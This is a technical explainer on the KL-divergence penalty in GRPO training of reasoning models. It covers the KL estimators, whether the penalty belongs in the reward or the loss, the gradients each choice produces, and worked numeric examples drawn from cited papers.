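# The KL penalty in GRPO training of reasoning models: in the reward, in the loss, or removed

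## Background: what the KL penalty does and how it is estimated

Developers add a KL penalty when training a language model by reinforcement learning to keep it close to an earlier copy of itself. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. OpenAI researchers used it in 2019 to train language models on human preferences, and it soon became standard in such training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm behind many models that reason step by step about mathematics and code, kept the penalty but moved it from the reward to the loss. From 2025, many developers of reasoning models dropped it. Whether they were right to do so depends on what the penalty was for, and partly on how it is calculated.

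### Learning from scored responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It generates a response by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its weights.

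A round of training starts with a prompt x. The policy samples a response y, and a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward R(x, y). The aim is to adjust θ so that the average reward rises. The awkward part is that the reward usually has no slope with respect to θ: a program that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no direction in which to move the weights. Policy gradient methods get round this with an identity:

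∇E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and E is the average over sampled responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the equation from ∇π = π·∇log π. Computing the right-hand side requires only samples, their rewards and the gradients of their log-probabilities, all of which training software can supply. In effect, each update raises the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward.

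On its own, this method is noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, and the result is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, so the two right ones have an advantage of +0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.5. Including each response's own reward in the mean makes all four advantages a quarter smaller than they would be otherwise, but does not change their signs. Older methods train a second network, the value model, to predict the baseline.

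### KL divergence and the objective

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

This is the average of the log-ratio over samples from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, gives each of them a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms,

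KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

KL(π_ref‖π_θ) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

The first quantity, an average over the policy's samples, is the reverse KL. The second, an average over the reference model's samples, is the forward KL. The gap between them grows as the policy moves further from the reference model. When the policy's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.637 and the forward KL is 1.614. If the probability of B falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.693, while the forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL is therefore fairly small when the policy drops a response that the reference model would have written, but large when the policy favours one that the reference model would almost never write.

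Training with a KL penalty uses the reverse direction. The policy should maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of distance and β = 0 means no penalty. This objective has an exact solution, at least for a policy that can take any form. As Lambert shows, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the odds of a right answer therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β). A reference model that is right 20% of the time would turn into a policy that is right about 40% of the time at β = 1, and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. A small penalty does not, in principle, stand in the way of high accuracy, though it may still slow the route there.

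### Why training on human feedback adopted the penalty

Human feedback is too slow to score millions of samples, so researchers train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would choose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four texts and fitted a reward model to their choices. When the texts all come from the original language model, the reward model learns only about that kind of text, and its scores may mean nothing for text from a policy that has moved far from the original. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β·log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward mainly to keep the policy in the range where the scores hold. They also wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the text coherent and on topic, since in some tasks their labellers judged only style.

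They also trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a reward from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy continued quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness gave slightly more varied gibberish with the same score, so it was not a substitute for the KL penalty.

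That classifier was a somewhat artificial stand-in for human judgement, so Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' (2020) test with a real reward model, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, is more telling. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts at a range of β values and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model still predicted a high preference, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is good evidence for the original purpose of the penalty, because the same reward model was useful near its training data but misleading far from it.

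A second purpose of the KL penalty is to limit forgetting. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), which rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source text, used the penalty partly to keep the policy from forgetting how to summarise. The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the safety and helpfulness scores of models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems fell as the KL grew, though larger models lost less.

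These are correlations, so penalizing distance may not prevent the problems that distance predicts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, tested this. Training on human feedback had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. Raising β greatly reduced reward and never fully restored performance on the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD. Mixing in some of the original pretraining objective worked better. Reinforcement learning may also need less protection than other training. In the experiments in *RL's Razor*, methods that learn from the policy's own current samples reached the same accuracy on a new task with a much smaller KL shift than methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

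### Estimating the penalty from samples

The early human-feedback projects mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm with a value model. The reward model scores only the finished response, but the penalty applies token by token. In the usual form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out, the token y_t contributes

−β·log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t))

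to the reward, where y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled since the reference model costs about 0.07, and one whose probability has halved earns about 0.07. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, these amounts add up to −β times the log-ratio of the whole response. PPO then computes advantages from the combined rewards, treating the penalty as a plain number like any other reward.

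Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2% at a time.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over all possible responses, not the log-ratio of a single one. There are too many possible responses to compute this average exactly. The GPT-2 model in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even their 24-token continuations allow more than 10^112 different texts. A program can sum over the vocabulary at a single position if it has both models' full next-token distributions there, but it still has to sample the preceding tokens. Much code keeps only the log-probability of the token the policy sampled.

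Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short note that later work on GRPO relies on, compares three estimates that need nothing more than that. With r = π_ref/π_θ for the sampled token or response, they are:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

In the example with two responses, where the exact reverse KL is 0.368, they take these values:

| | If the policy samples A (probability 0.9) | If it samples B (probability 0.1) | Average |
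|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.556 | 5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 is the definition of the KL divergence applied to one sample. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true value, but it is negative whenever the policy gives the sample a lower probability than the reference model does. k2 is never negative, and it is biased: here it comes out 23% too low. The bias fades as the two models approach each other, because k2 and the true KL then have the same curvature. k3 is both unbiased and never negative. It adds r − 1 to k1, and r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples because the reference probabilities sum to one. The result cannot fall below zero because log r is never greater than r − 1.

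Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. For two that nearly coincide, with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. For two further apart, with a true KL of 0.5, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, and the standard deviation of k3 was 1.7 times the true value, against 2 times for k1. In the table above, k3 loses its advantage entirely and has a slightly larger standard deviation than k1 (0.67 against 0.66), because k3 grows in proportion to r, and r is large for responses that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

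PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of one implementation, states that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution in the denominator of r. Training often breaks this condition by reusing samples from a slightly older policy. All of these properties concern the value of the estimate and don't guarantee anything about its gradient.

### Clipping limits a different distance

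PPO's best-known feature, clipping, is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. PPO clips because it takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so after the first step the policy differs from the old policy, π_old, that generated them. The method, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), computes the ratio π_θ/π_old for each sampled action (for a language model, each token) and clips it to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With this range, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. On simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on how far the policy could move.

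Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which scored 0.74 at best. It measured distance from π_old rather than from a reference model, so it served the same purpose as clipping.

After each batch, the current policy becomes the new π_old, so clipping limits the size of each update but not the total change over training. A token whose probability rises 20% in each of ten batches ends up more than six times as likely as at the start. The reference model stays fixed, so the KL penalty grows with the policy's total drift from it. Setting β to zero removes this penalty but leaves clipping in place.

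### When the reward is a rule

Reasoning models mostly learn from verifiable rewards, which a rule computes by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on a program. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a typical scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and keeps a KL penalty in its PPO and GRPO runs. Lambert observes, however, that KL penalties became less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that they were turned off in many adaptations of human-feedback code to reasoning.

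The original argument for the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a rule-based answer checker, which does not become less accurate merely because the text before the answer is unfamiliar. The policy can still drift into exploiting loopholes in the rule. The argument that the penalty limits forgetting still applies, because it does not depend on the source of the reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that under a right-or-wrong reward, infinitely many policies get a perfect score, including one that always repeats a single correct answer. The reward alone cannot separate these policies, but the KL term can. In one of the paper's examples, three of five possible outputs are correct, and the base model gives those three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that produces only the correct outputs, in the same proportions as the base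 model, has a reverse KL of 0.69 from the base model, while a policy that always produces the first correct output has a reverse KL of 2.30. Both earn a reward of 1, so at any β above zero the more varied policy has the higher KL-penalized objective.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because a real network rarely reaches a perfect score, and small differences in accuracy can then outweigh the penalty. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on the same five outputs. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions, while the other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy has the higher penalized reward when β is below about 0.06.

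## DeepSeekMath, 2024: the penalty moves from the reward to the loss

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO mainly to save memory while training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems. PPO usually needs a value model about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to predict the outcome at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. GRPO replaces the value model with a group baseline, which by Lambert's count cuts the networks in memory from three (policy, reference model and value model) to two.

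In PPO, the value model learns to predict the remaining reward minus the KL penalties, so its baseline accounts for both at every token. GRPO's baseline is a group average, which is a single number for the whole group. Shao and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the loss.

### The GRPO objective

For each question x, the old policy generates a group of G responses y_1, …, y_G, and each one receives a reward R_i. Training then maximises

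J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_it·A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·k3_it } ]

where i runs over the responses, t over the tokens of a response, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The loss is −J, so the penalty enters the loss with a plus sign.

The advantage is A_i = (R_i − mean)/std, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the differences from the mean are ±0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives advantages of ±1. If only one response in 64 is right, its advantage is +7.9 and each of the others gets −0.13. Every token in a response has the same advantage. The group mean is a good substitute for the value model. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm that knows the policy's true value function.

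The ratio ρ_it is π_θ/π_old for the token, clipped as in PPO. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of samples, so π_θ still equaled π_old when they computed the gradient. Every ratio was 1, and the clipping had no effect. The KL term was therefore the only part of the objective that limited how far the policy moved in the original GRPO run.

The loss is averaged first over the tokens of each response, through the factor 1/|y_i|, and then over responses. A token in a 100-token response therefore has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. This weighting applies to both the reward term and the penalty.

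The last term, the k3 estimate for the sampled token, is inside the braces but outside the min, so clipping does not apply to it. If later updates on the same batch push a token's ratio past the clipping limit, the reward may stop contributing to that token's gradient, but the penalty still contributes. Shao and colleagues chose k3 because it is unbiased and never negative, whereas the penalty in PPO had used k1. They therefore changed the estimator and the placement at the same time. Differentiating k3 does not give the gradient of the KL divergence it estimates.

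*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) still gives the same objective, with a fixed reference model and the k3 term inside the braces. It adds only a small constant to the denominator of the advantage, which prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

### Why a penalty in the reward complicates the advantage

Shao and colleagues give one reason for the move, which is that it avoids "complicating the calculation of" the advantage. They do not say what the complication would be. A small example with made-up numbers, not taken from their paper, shows that it is more than an inconvenience.

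Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, so each earns a reward of 1. Their log-ratios, log(π_θ/π_ref) for the whole response, are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and β is 0.04. Subtracting β times the log-ratio from each reward gives scores with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.089.

| Log-ratio | Score with KL in reward | Advantage with KL in reward | Reward advantage with KL in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
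| 2 | 0.92 | +1.34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.76 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.68 | −1.34 | 0 |

With KL in the reward, the advantages are as large as those in a group where half the answers are wrong, although these responses differ only in their distance from the reference model. Lowering β does not help unless β is so tiny that the small constant in the denominator damps the advantages. At β = 0.0004 the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, but their differences and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages do not change. Four wrong responses with these log-ratios would get the same advantages, so the update would raise the probability of a wrong answer because it had stayed close to the reference model.

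The cancellation comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, not from subtracting the group mean. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains it for a multiplier on right-or-wrong rewards. A factor shared by the whole group scales the centred rewards and their standard deviation equally, so the division removes it. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the advantages in the example would be ±0.12 and ±0.04, and they would shrink in proportion to β.

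With KL in the loss, the four reward advantages are zero, so the reward has no effect on the update. *PowerAtlas* (2026), which applies GRPO to scheduling electricity and computing together, proves this for any group with identical rewards and notes that the separate KL term may still contribute a gradient. That gradient is proportional to the KL coefficient β.

Most groups are less extreme. Suppose the fourth response, with a log-ratio of 8, is wrong. With KL in the reward, the advantages become 0.73, 0.57, 0.42 and −1.72. Without the penalty, they would be 0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for the wrong one, so the penalty separates the correct responses only a little. One extra unit of log-ratio lowers the advantage by 0.08 in this group, compared with 0.45 in the group where every response was correct. Lowering β also weakens the effect in this group, to about 0.009 at β = 0.004.

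Putting the KL penalty in the reward therefore does more damage the more often all the responses in a group earn the same reward. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all the responses will be correct in 59% of groups of five, but in only about 0.1% of groups of 64. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 and a learned reward model, whose graded scores almost never tie, so a whole group would hardly ever have earned the same reward. Such ties became common when developers combined GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and small groups. They also become more common during a successful run, as the policy learns to answer more questions reliably.

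### How far the argument goes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem more generally in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1−p)), and dividing the gradient of p by it gives the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. GRPO's average update therefore follows the gradient of 2·arcsin√p rather than that of p. This result holds only if the denominator is the standard deviation of the correctness rewards alone. Adding a penalty to the reward changes the denominator, which changes the objective that GRPO optimises.

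Yao and colleagues also trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five responses per problem. All three runs with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed. The runs with the penalty in the loss, or with no penalty, solved between 77% and 92% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

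Three collapses out of three are strong evidence against this combination in this setting, but weaker evidence about the cause. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the changed objective and say that tuning cannot remove it, but the arithmetic above shows that a smaller β does reduce the distortion in mixed groups. With groups of five, the groups with identical rewards may have done most of the harm. Their comparisons do not include a run that subtracted the group mean but skipped the division, which would have helped to settle this. *UpSkill* (2026), a method for making a model's responses more varied, still puts the penalty in the reward. It subtracts β times the log-ratio of the whole response from the correctness reward, adds a diversity bonus, and optimises the total with GRPO.

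Another objection to putting the KL penalty in the reward is that it adds noise. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, argues that the penalty brings a signal unrelated to the task into the comparison between responses and so inflates the variance of the advantage. This is true if distance from the reference model is unrelated to correctness. But the variance of R − βL, where L is the log-ratio, is Var(R) + β²Var(L) − 2β·Cov(R, L), so it can be lower than Var(R) if the correct responses are also the ones that have moved furthest. The extra variance may also be small. With the log-ratios in the example and β = 0.04, β²Var(L) is 0.008, while the variance of the reward in a group with three correct answers out of four is 0.19. Longer responses can have more widely spread log-ratios, and doubling the spread quadruples β²Var(L).

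Even when the penalty is in the loss, its strength relative to the reward depends on the standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning vehicle trajectories, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO's division at least doubles the reward term in the update and leaves the KL term unchanged. Removing the division without adjusting β may therefore let the penalty dominate and suppress improvement. The relative strength also varies between questions. Measured against the undivided reward, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 when half the responses are right, and like 0.005 when one in 64 is. Putting KL in the reward keeps its weight relative to the reward constant but lets the size of its effect on the update vary from group to group, whereas putting it in the loss fixes the scale of its effect and lets the relative weight vary.

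### Process rewards and per-token penalties

So far, the penalty in the reward has been one number per response. PPO instead applies a penalty to each token, and there are several ways to try this in GRPO.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. This version pools all the step scores in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for every step that ends at or after it. A per-token KL penalty looks like a process reward with very short steps, so this formula might seem to suit it.

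Normalizing a pool of per-token rewards does not suit a per-token KL penalty at all. In the first batch of training, the policy still equals the reference model, so every penalty is zero. If the batch has two responses of 1,000 tokens each, one right and one wrong, the pool contains 2,000 rewards, of which 1,999 are 0 and one is 1. Their standard deviation is 0.022, and the first tokens of the two responses get advantages of about +22 and −22. Scoring the responses as wholes would give +1 and −1. Giving every token its own reward to make room for the penalty has therefore multiplied these advantages by about 22, and the factor grows with the length of the responses.

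Yao and colleagues consider normalising separately at each token position instead. This works poorly when responses differ in length. If four responses have 100, 200, 300 and 900 tokens, only one is left after token 300 and has nothing to be compared with. Small groups make the estimates noisy even at early positions. The third possibility is to subtract the penalty from the whole response's reward, as in the worked example, but then every token shares the penalty, including tokens whose probabilities have not changed.

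Their own method computes the advantage from the correctness reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This keeps β out of the normalisation but still penalises each token separately. On the 30-billion-parameter model, it beat KL in loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, but on the 4-billion-parameter model it did so on only two.

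Putting the penalty in the loss avoids these choices, because the k3 term is the same whether the advantage comes from whole responses or from steps. This is probably the simplest reading of what Shao and colleagues meant by not complicating the calculation.

### The original run

Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They set β to 0.04 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁶, sampled 64 responses per question, and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. The rewards came from a learned reward model built on DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, so the original argument for the KL penalty, that a reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data, still applied to this first GRPO run. Rule-based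 rewards, which weakened that argument, became common with GRPO later.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. On CMATH, a Chinese benchmark with no questions in the reinforcement learning data, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. These were excellent results for an open model in early 2024, when GPT-4 scored 52.9% on MATH, but they are no longer competitive. Yao and colleagues measured 56.7% on MATH500 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model a quarter of DeepSeekMath's size, before any reinforcement learning.

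Shao and colleagues also found that training improved the accuracy of the majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce, and suggested that their questions and simple sampling method might be part of the reason. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point could have the same effect, but they report no run with β = 0 to test this.

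The paper does not test the KL term. Its reinforcement learning experiments compare GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples, whole-response scores with per-step scores, and one round of training with two. None of them moves the penalty back to the reward, replaces k3 with k1, or varies β. The good results show that GRPO can work with the KL term in the loss at β = 0.04, but not that this placement is better than the old one or that the run needed a penalty.

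### Iterative GRPO already resets the reference model

In the paper's pseudocode, titled "Iterative Group Relative Policy Optimization", each round of the outer loop begins by copying the current policy into the reference model. The policy then trains for a number of steps with that copy as the reference. At the end of the round, the reward model trains on fresh samples from the policy mixed with 10% of its earlier data. GRPO thus included reference resets from the beginning, a year before developers of reasoning models used them more widely.

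Each reset sets the KL divergence back to zero, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over the whole run. Under the plain KL-penalised objective, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, one full round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(R/β), before rescaling. Two rounds with the same reward multiply them by exp(2R/β), the same as one round at half the β. Two rounds at β = 0.04 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.02, and ten rounds to one at 0.004.

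Shao and colleagues introduced the outer loop because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise an improved policy. They tried two rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model and reported significant gains on both benchmarks, especially in the first round. Since the reward model and the reference model changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from resetting the reference model.

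## What gradient each placement produces

Shao and colleagues chose k3 for GRPO because its average equals the reverse KL. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value, and an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient, or one that averages to zero. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found this mistake in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in several open-source training projects. The derivations below assume on-policy training, in which each update uses fresh samples from the current policy, as in the original GRPO run.

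### Two parts of one gradient

Let k(y) be any of the three estimates, computed on a sampled response y. Its average is Σ π_θ(y)·k(y). The weights θ appear twice in this sum: in the probabilities, and inside k, which contains π_θ. The product rule therefore gives two terms, and replacing ∇π with π·∇log π, as in the policy gradient, turns them into

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π_θ]

The first term is the change in the estimate for a given response. The second comes from the change in how often the policy produces each response.

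*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) matches the two terms to the two placements. With KL in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled response as fixed data and ignores how the weights affected the sampling, so it returns only ∇k. With KL in the reward, the estimate is a plain number that multiplies ∇log π_θ like any other reward, so only the second term, k∇log π_θ, remains. Each placement drops one term, and whether that does any harm depends on the estimate.

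### The gradient of each estimate

k1 is log(π_θ/π_ref), and the reference model does not depend on θ, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π_θ. This averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the whole gradient of the reverse KL must lie in the second term:

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ]

k1 in reward, the usual penalty in PPO, therefore has the correct gradient. This holds only if nothing rescales the reward afterwards, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does rescale it. k1 in loss has no regularising effect at any β. The reference model has dropped out of its gradient, and all that remains is random noise that grows with β.

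For k2, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ. This is the quantity inside the average above, so k2 in loss has the correct gradient even though k2 is the one estimate with the wrong average. The full gradient of E[k2] includes the second term and is not the gradient of the reverse KL, but automatic differentiation omits that term, which cancels the error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k1 in reward and k2 in loss are equivalent on-policy, and they recommend either one.

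For k3, the gradient is (1 − r)·∇log π_θ. The 1 contributes nothing on average. In the other part, r = π_ref/π_θ cancels the policy's sampling probabilities and replaces them with the reference model's:

E[−r · ∇log π_θ] = −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

The penalty in GRPO's loss therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos use the two names the other way round and call this the reverse KL.)

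Tang and Munos argue that this regularising effect is an accident. Schulman added r − 1 to k1 only to reduce the variance of the estimate, and adding any multiple λ(r − 1) would also have kept it unbiased. When this general version is used in the loss, its gradient is λ times the forward-KL gradient. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, with λ = 2 it is twice as strong, and a negative λ would push the policy away from the reference model.

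k3 in reward keeps the other term. Since the two terms must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, what remains is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Training then tries to minimise the difference between the two divergences, which can fall without limit, because the forward KL can become infinite while the reverse KL stays finite.

One way to correct the gradient of k3 is to put k3 in both the reward and the loss, as Shah and colleagues point out. The coefficients of ∇log π_θ are then k3 from the reward and 1 − r from the loss, which sum to −log r, or k1, on every sample. Another way is to multiply k3 in the loss by π_θ/π_old. This restores the missing term because the ratio has a gradient even when its value is 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 later used such a weight.

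Another proposal combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. The loss term is

k2 + stop(k3 − k2)

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The total equals k3, so a training log still shows k3's estimate of the KL, but only k2 contributes to the gradient.

### An example with two tokens

The earlier two-response example, now treated as a choice between two tokens, shows the differences most clearly. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives A a probability p. The only adjustable weight is the logit z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then ∇log π_θ is 1 − p when the policy samples A and −p when it samples B. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

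At p = 0.9, the log-ratio is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, so the correct gradient is

0.9 · 0.588 · 0.1 + 0.1 · (−1.609) · (−0.9) ≈ 0.198

It is positive, so the penalty rises with z, and training lowers z and brings p back towards 0.5. For k3 in loss, 1 − r replaces the log-ratio, which gives

0.9 · 0.444 · 0.1 + 0.1 · (−4) · (−0.9) = 0.4

For k3 in reward, the value of k3 takes that place:

0.9 · 0.143 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 2.391 · (−0.9) ≈ −0.202

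This gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. The k3 penalty is 2.391 when the policy samples B, which it already samples less often than the reference model does, and only 0.143 when it samples A. The larger penalty on B trains the policy to sample B even less. Subtracting a baseline would not help, because it lowers both penalties by the same amount.

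| Gradient with respect to the logit | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward or k2 in loss (correct) | 0.097 | 0.198 | 0.045 |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| k3 in reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | −0.445 |

Near the reference model, k3 in the loss gives almost the correct gradient. At p = 0.99 its gradient is about 11 times too large, mainly because the correct gradient has shrunk. The correct gradient, which is that of the reverse KL, peaks at about 0.224 when p is near 0.82. It then falls towards zero because the probability of A barely responds to the logit once the policy almost always picks A. The forward KL gradient approaches 0.5 instead.

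### Why k3 in loss can be both stronger and weaker

Liu and colleagues describe k3 in loss as a weaker constraint than k2. This seems to contradict the table, but they compare the coefficients of ∇log π_θ on individual samples, whereas the table shows averages. The correct coefficient is −log r, and k3's is 1 − r, the first-order approximation of −log r around r = 1. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the correct coefficient is 2.30 and k3's is 0.90. At a hundred times, they are 4.61 and 0.99, and k3's coefficient never exceeds 1. When a token has become a hundred times less likely, k3's coefficient is larger in magnitude, at −99 compared with the correct −4.61.

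A policy mostly samples tokens that it favours, so most samples fall where k3 gives a smaller gradient than k2. In the two-token example at p = 0.99, sampling A contributes 0.0050 to the gradient with k3 in the loss and 0.0068 with k2 in the loss. Sampling B contributes 48.5 with k3 and 3.9 with k2. B is sampled only once in a hundred times on average, but it accounts for almost all of k3's average gradient of 0.49. A group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no B, in which case k3 gives a smaller gradient than k2. Gradient clipping would shrink the large gradients from B and leave k3 weaker than k2 on average too.

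Liu and colleagues also show that the variance of k3's coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference model and the policy, which grows quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. In the example, this variance is 1.8 at p = 0.9 and 24 at p = 0.99, so k3's gradient can have high variance even when its estimate of the KL has low variance.

One penalty suggested for stability is the one used in MiniMax-01, a 2025 language model. Its coefficient, π_θ − π_ref, comes from the squared difference between the two models' probabilities and always lies between −1 and 1. Its weakness is that it hardly reacts to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the coefficient is about 0.01, while the log-ratio is 4.6.

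### Effects on later tokens

A response is a sequence of choices, and an early token affects all the text that follows. The reverse KL between whole responses is the sum of the token-level divergences at each position, averaged over text that the policy itself writes. Tang and Munos derive its gradient. Writing ℓ_s for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of token s, it is

E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π_θ(y_t) ]

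where T is the length of the response. Each token's coefficient includes its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out because a token cannot affect what came before it. A k2 loss that treats each token separately keeps only ℓ_t. It has the correct gradient for the choice at each position, given the text so far, but leaves out how that choice changes the text on which later choices depend.

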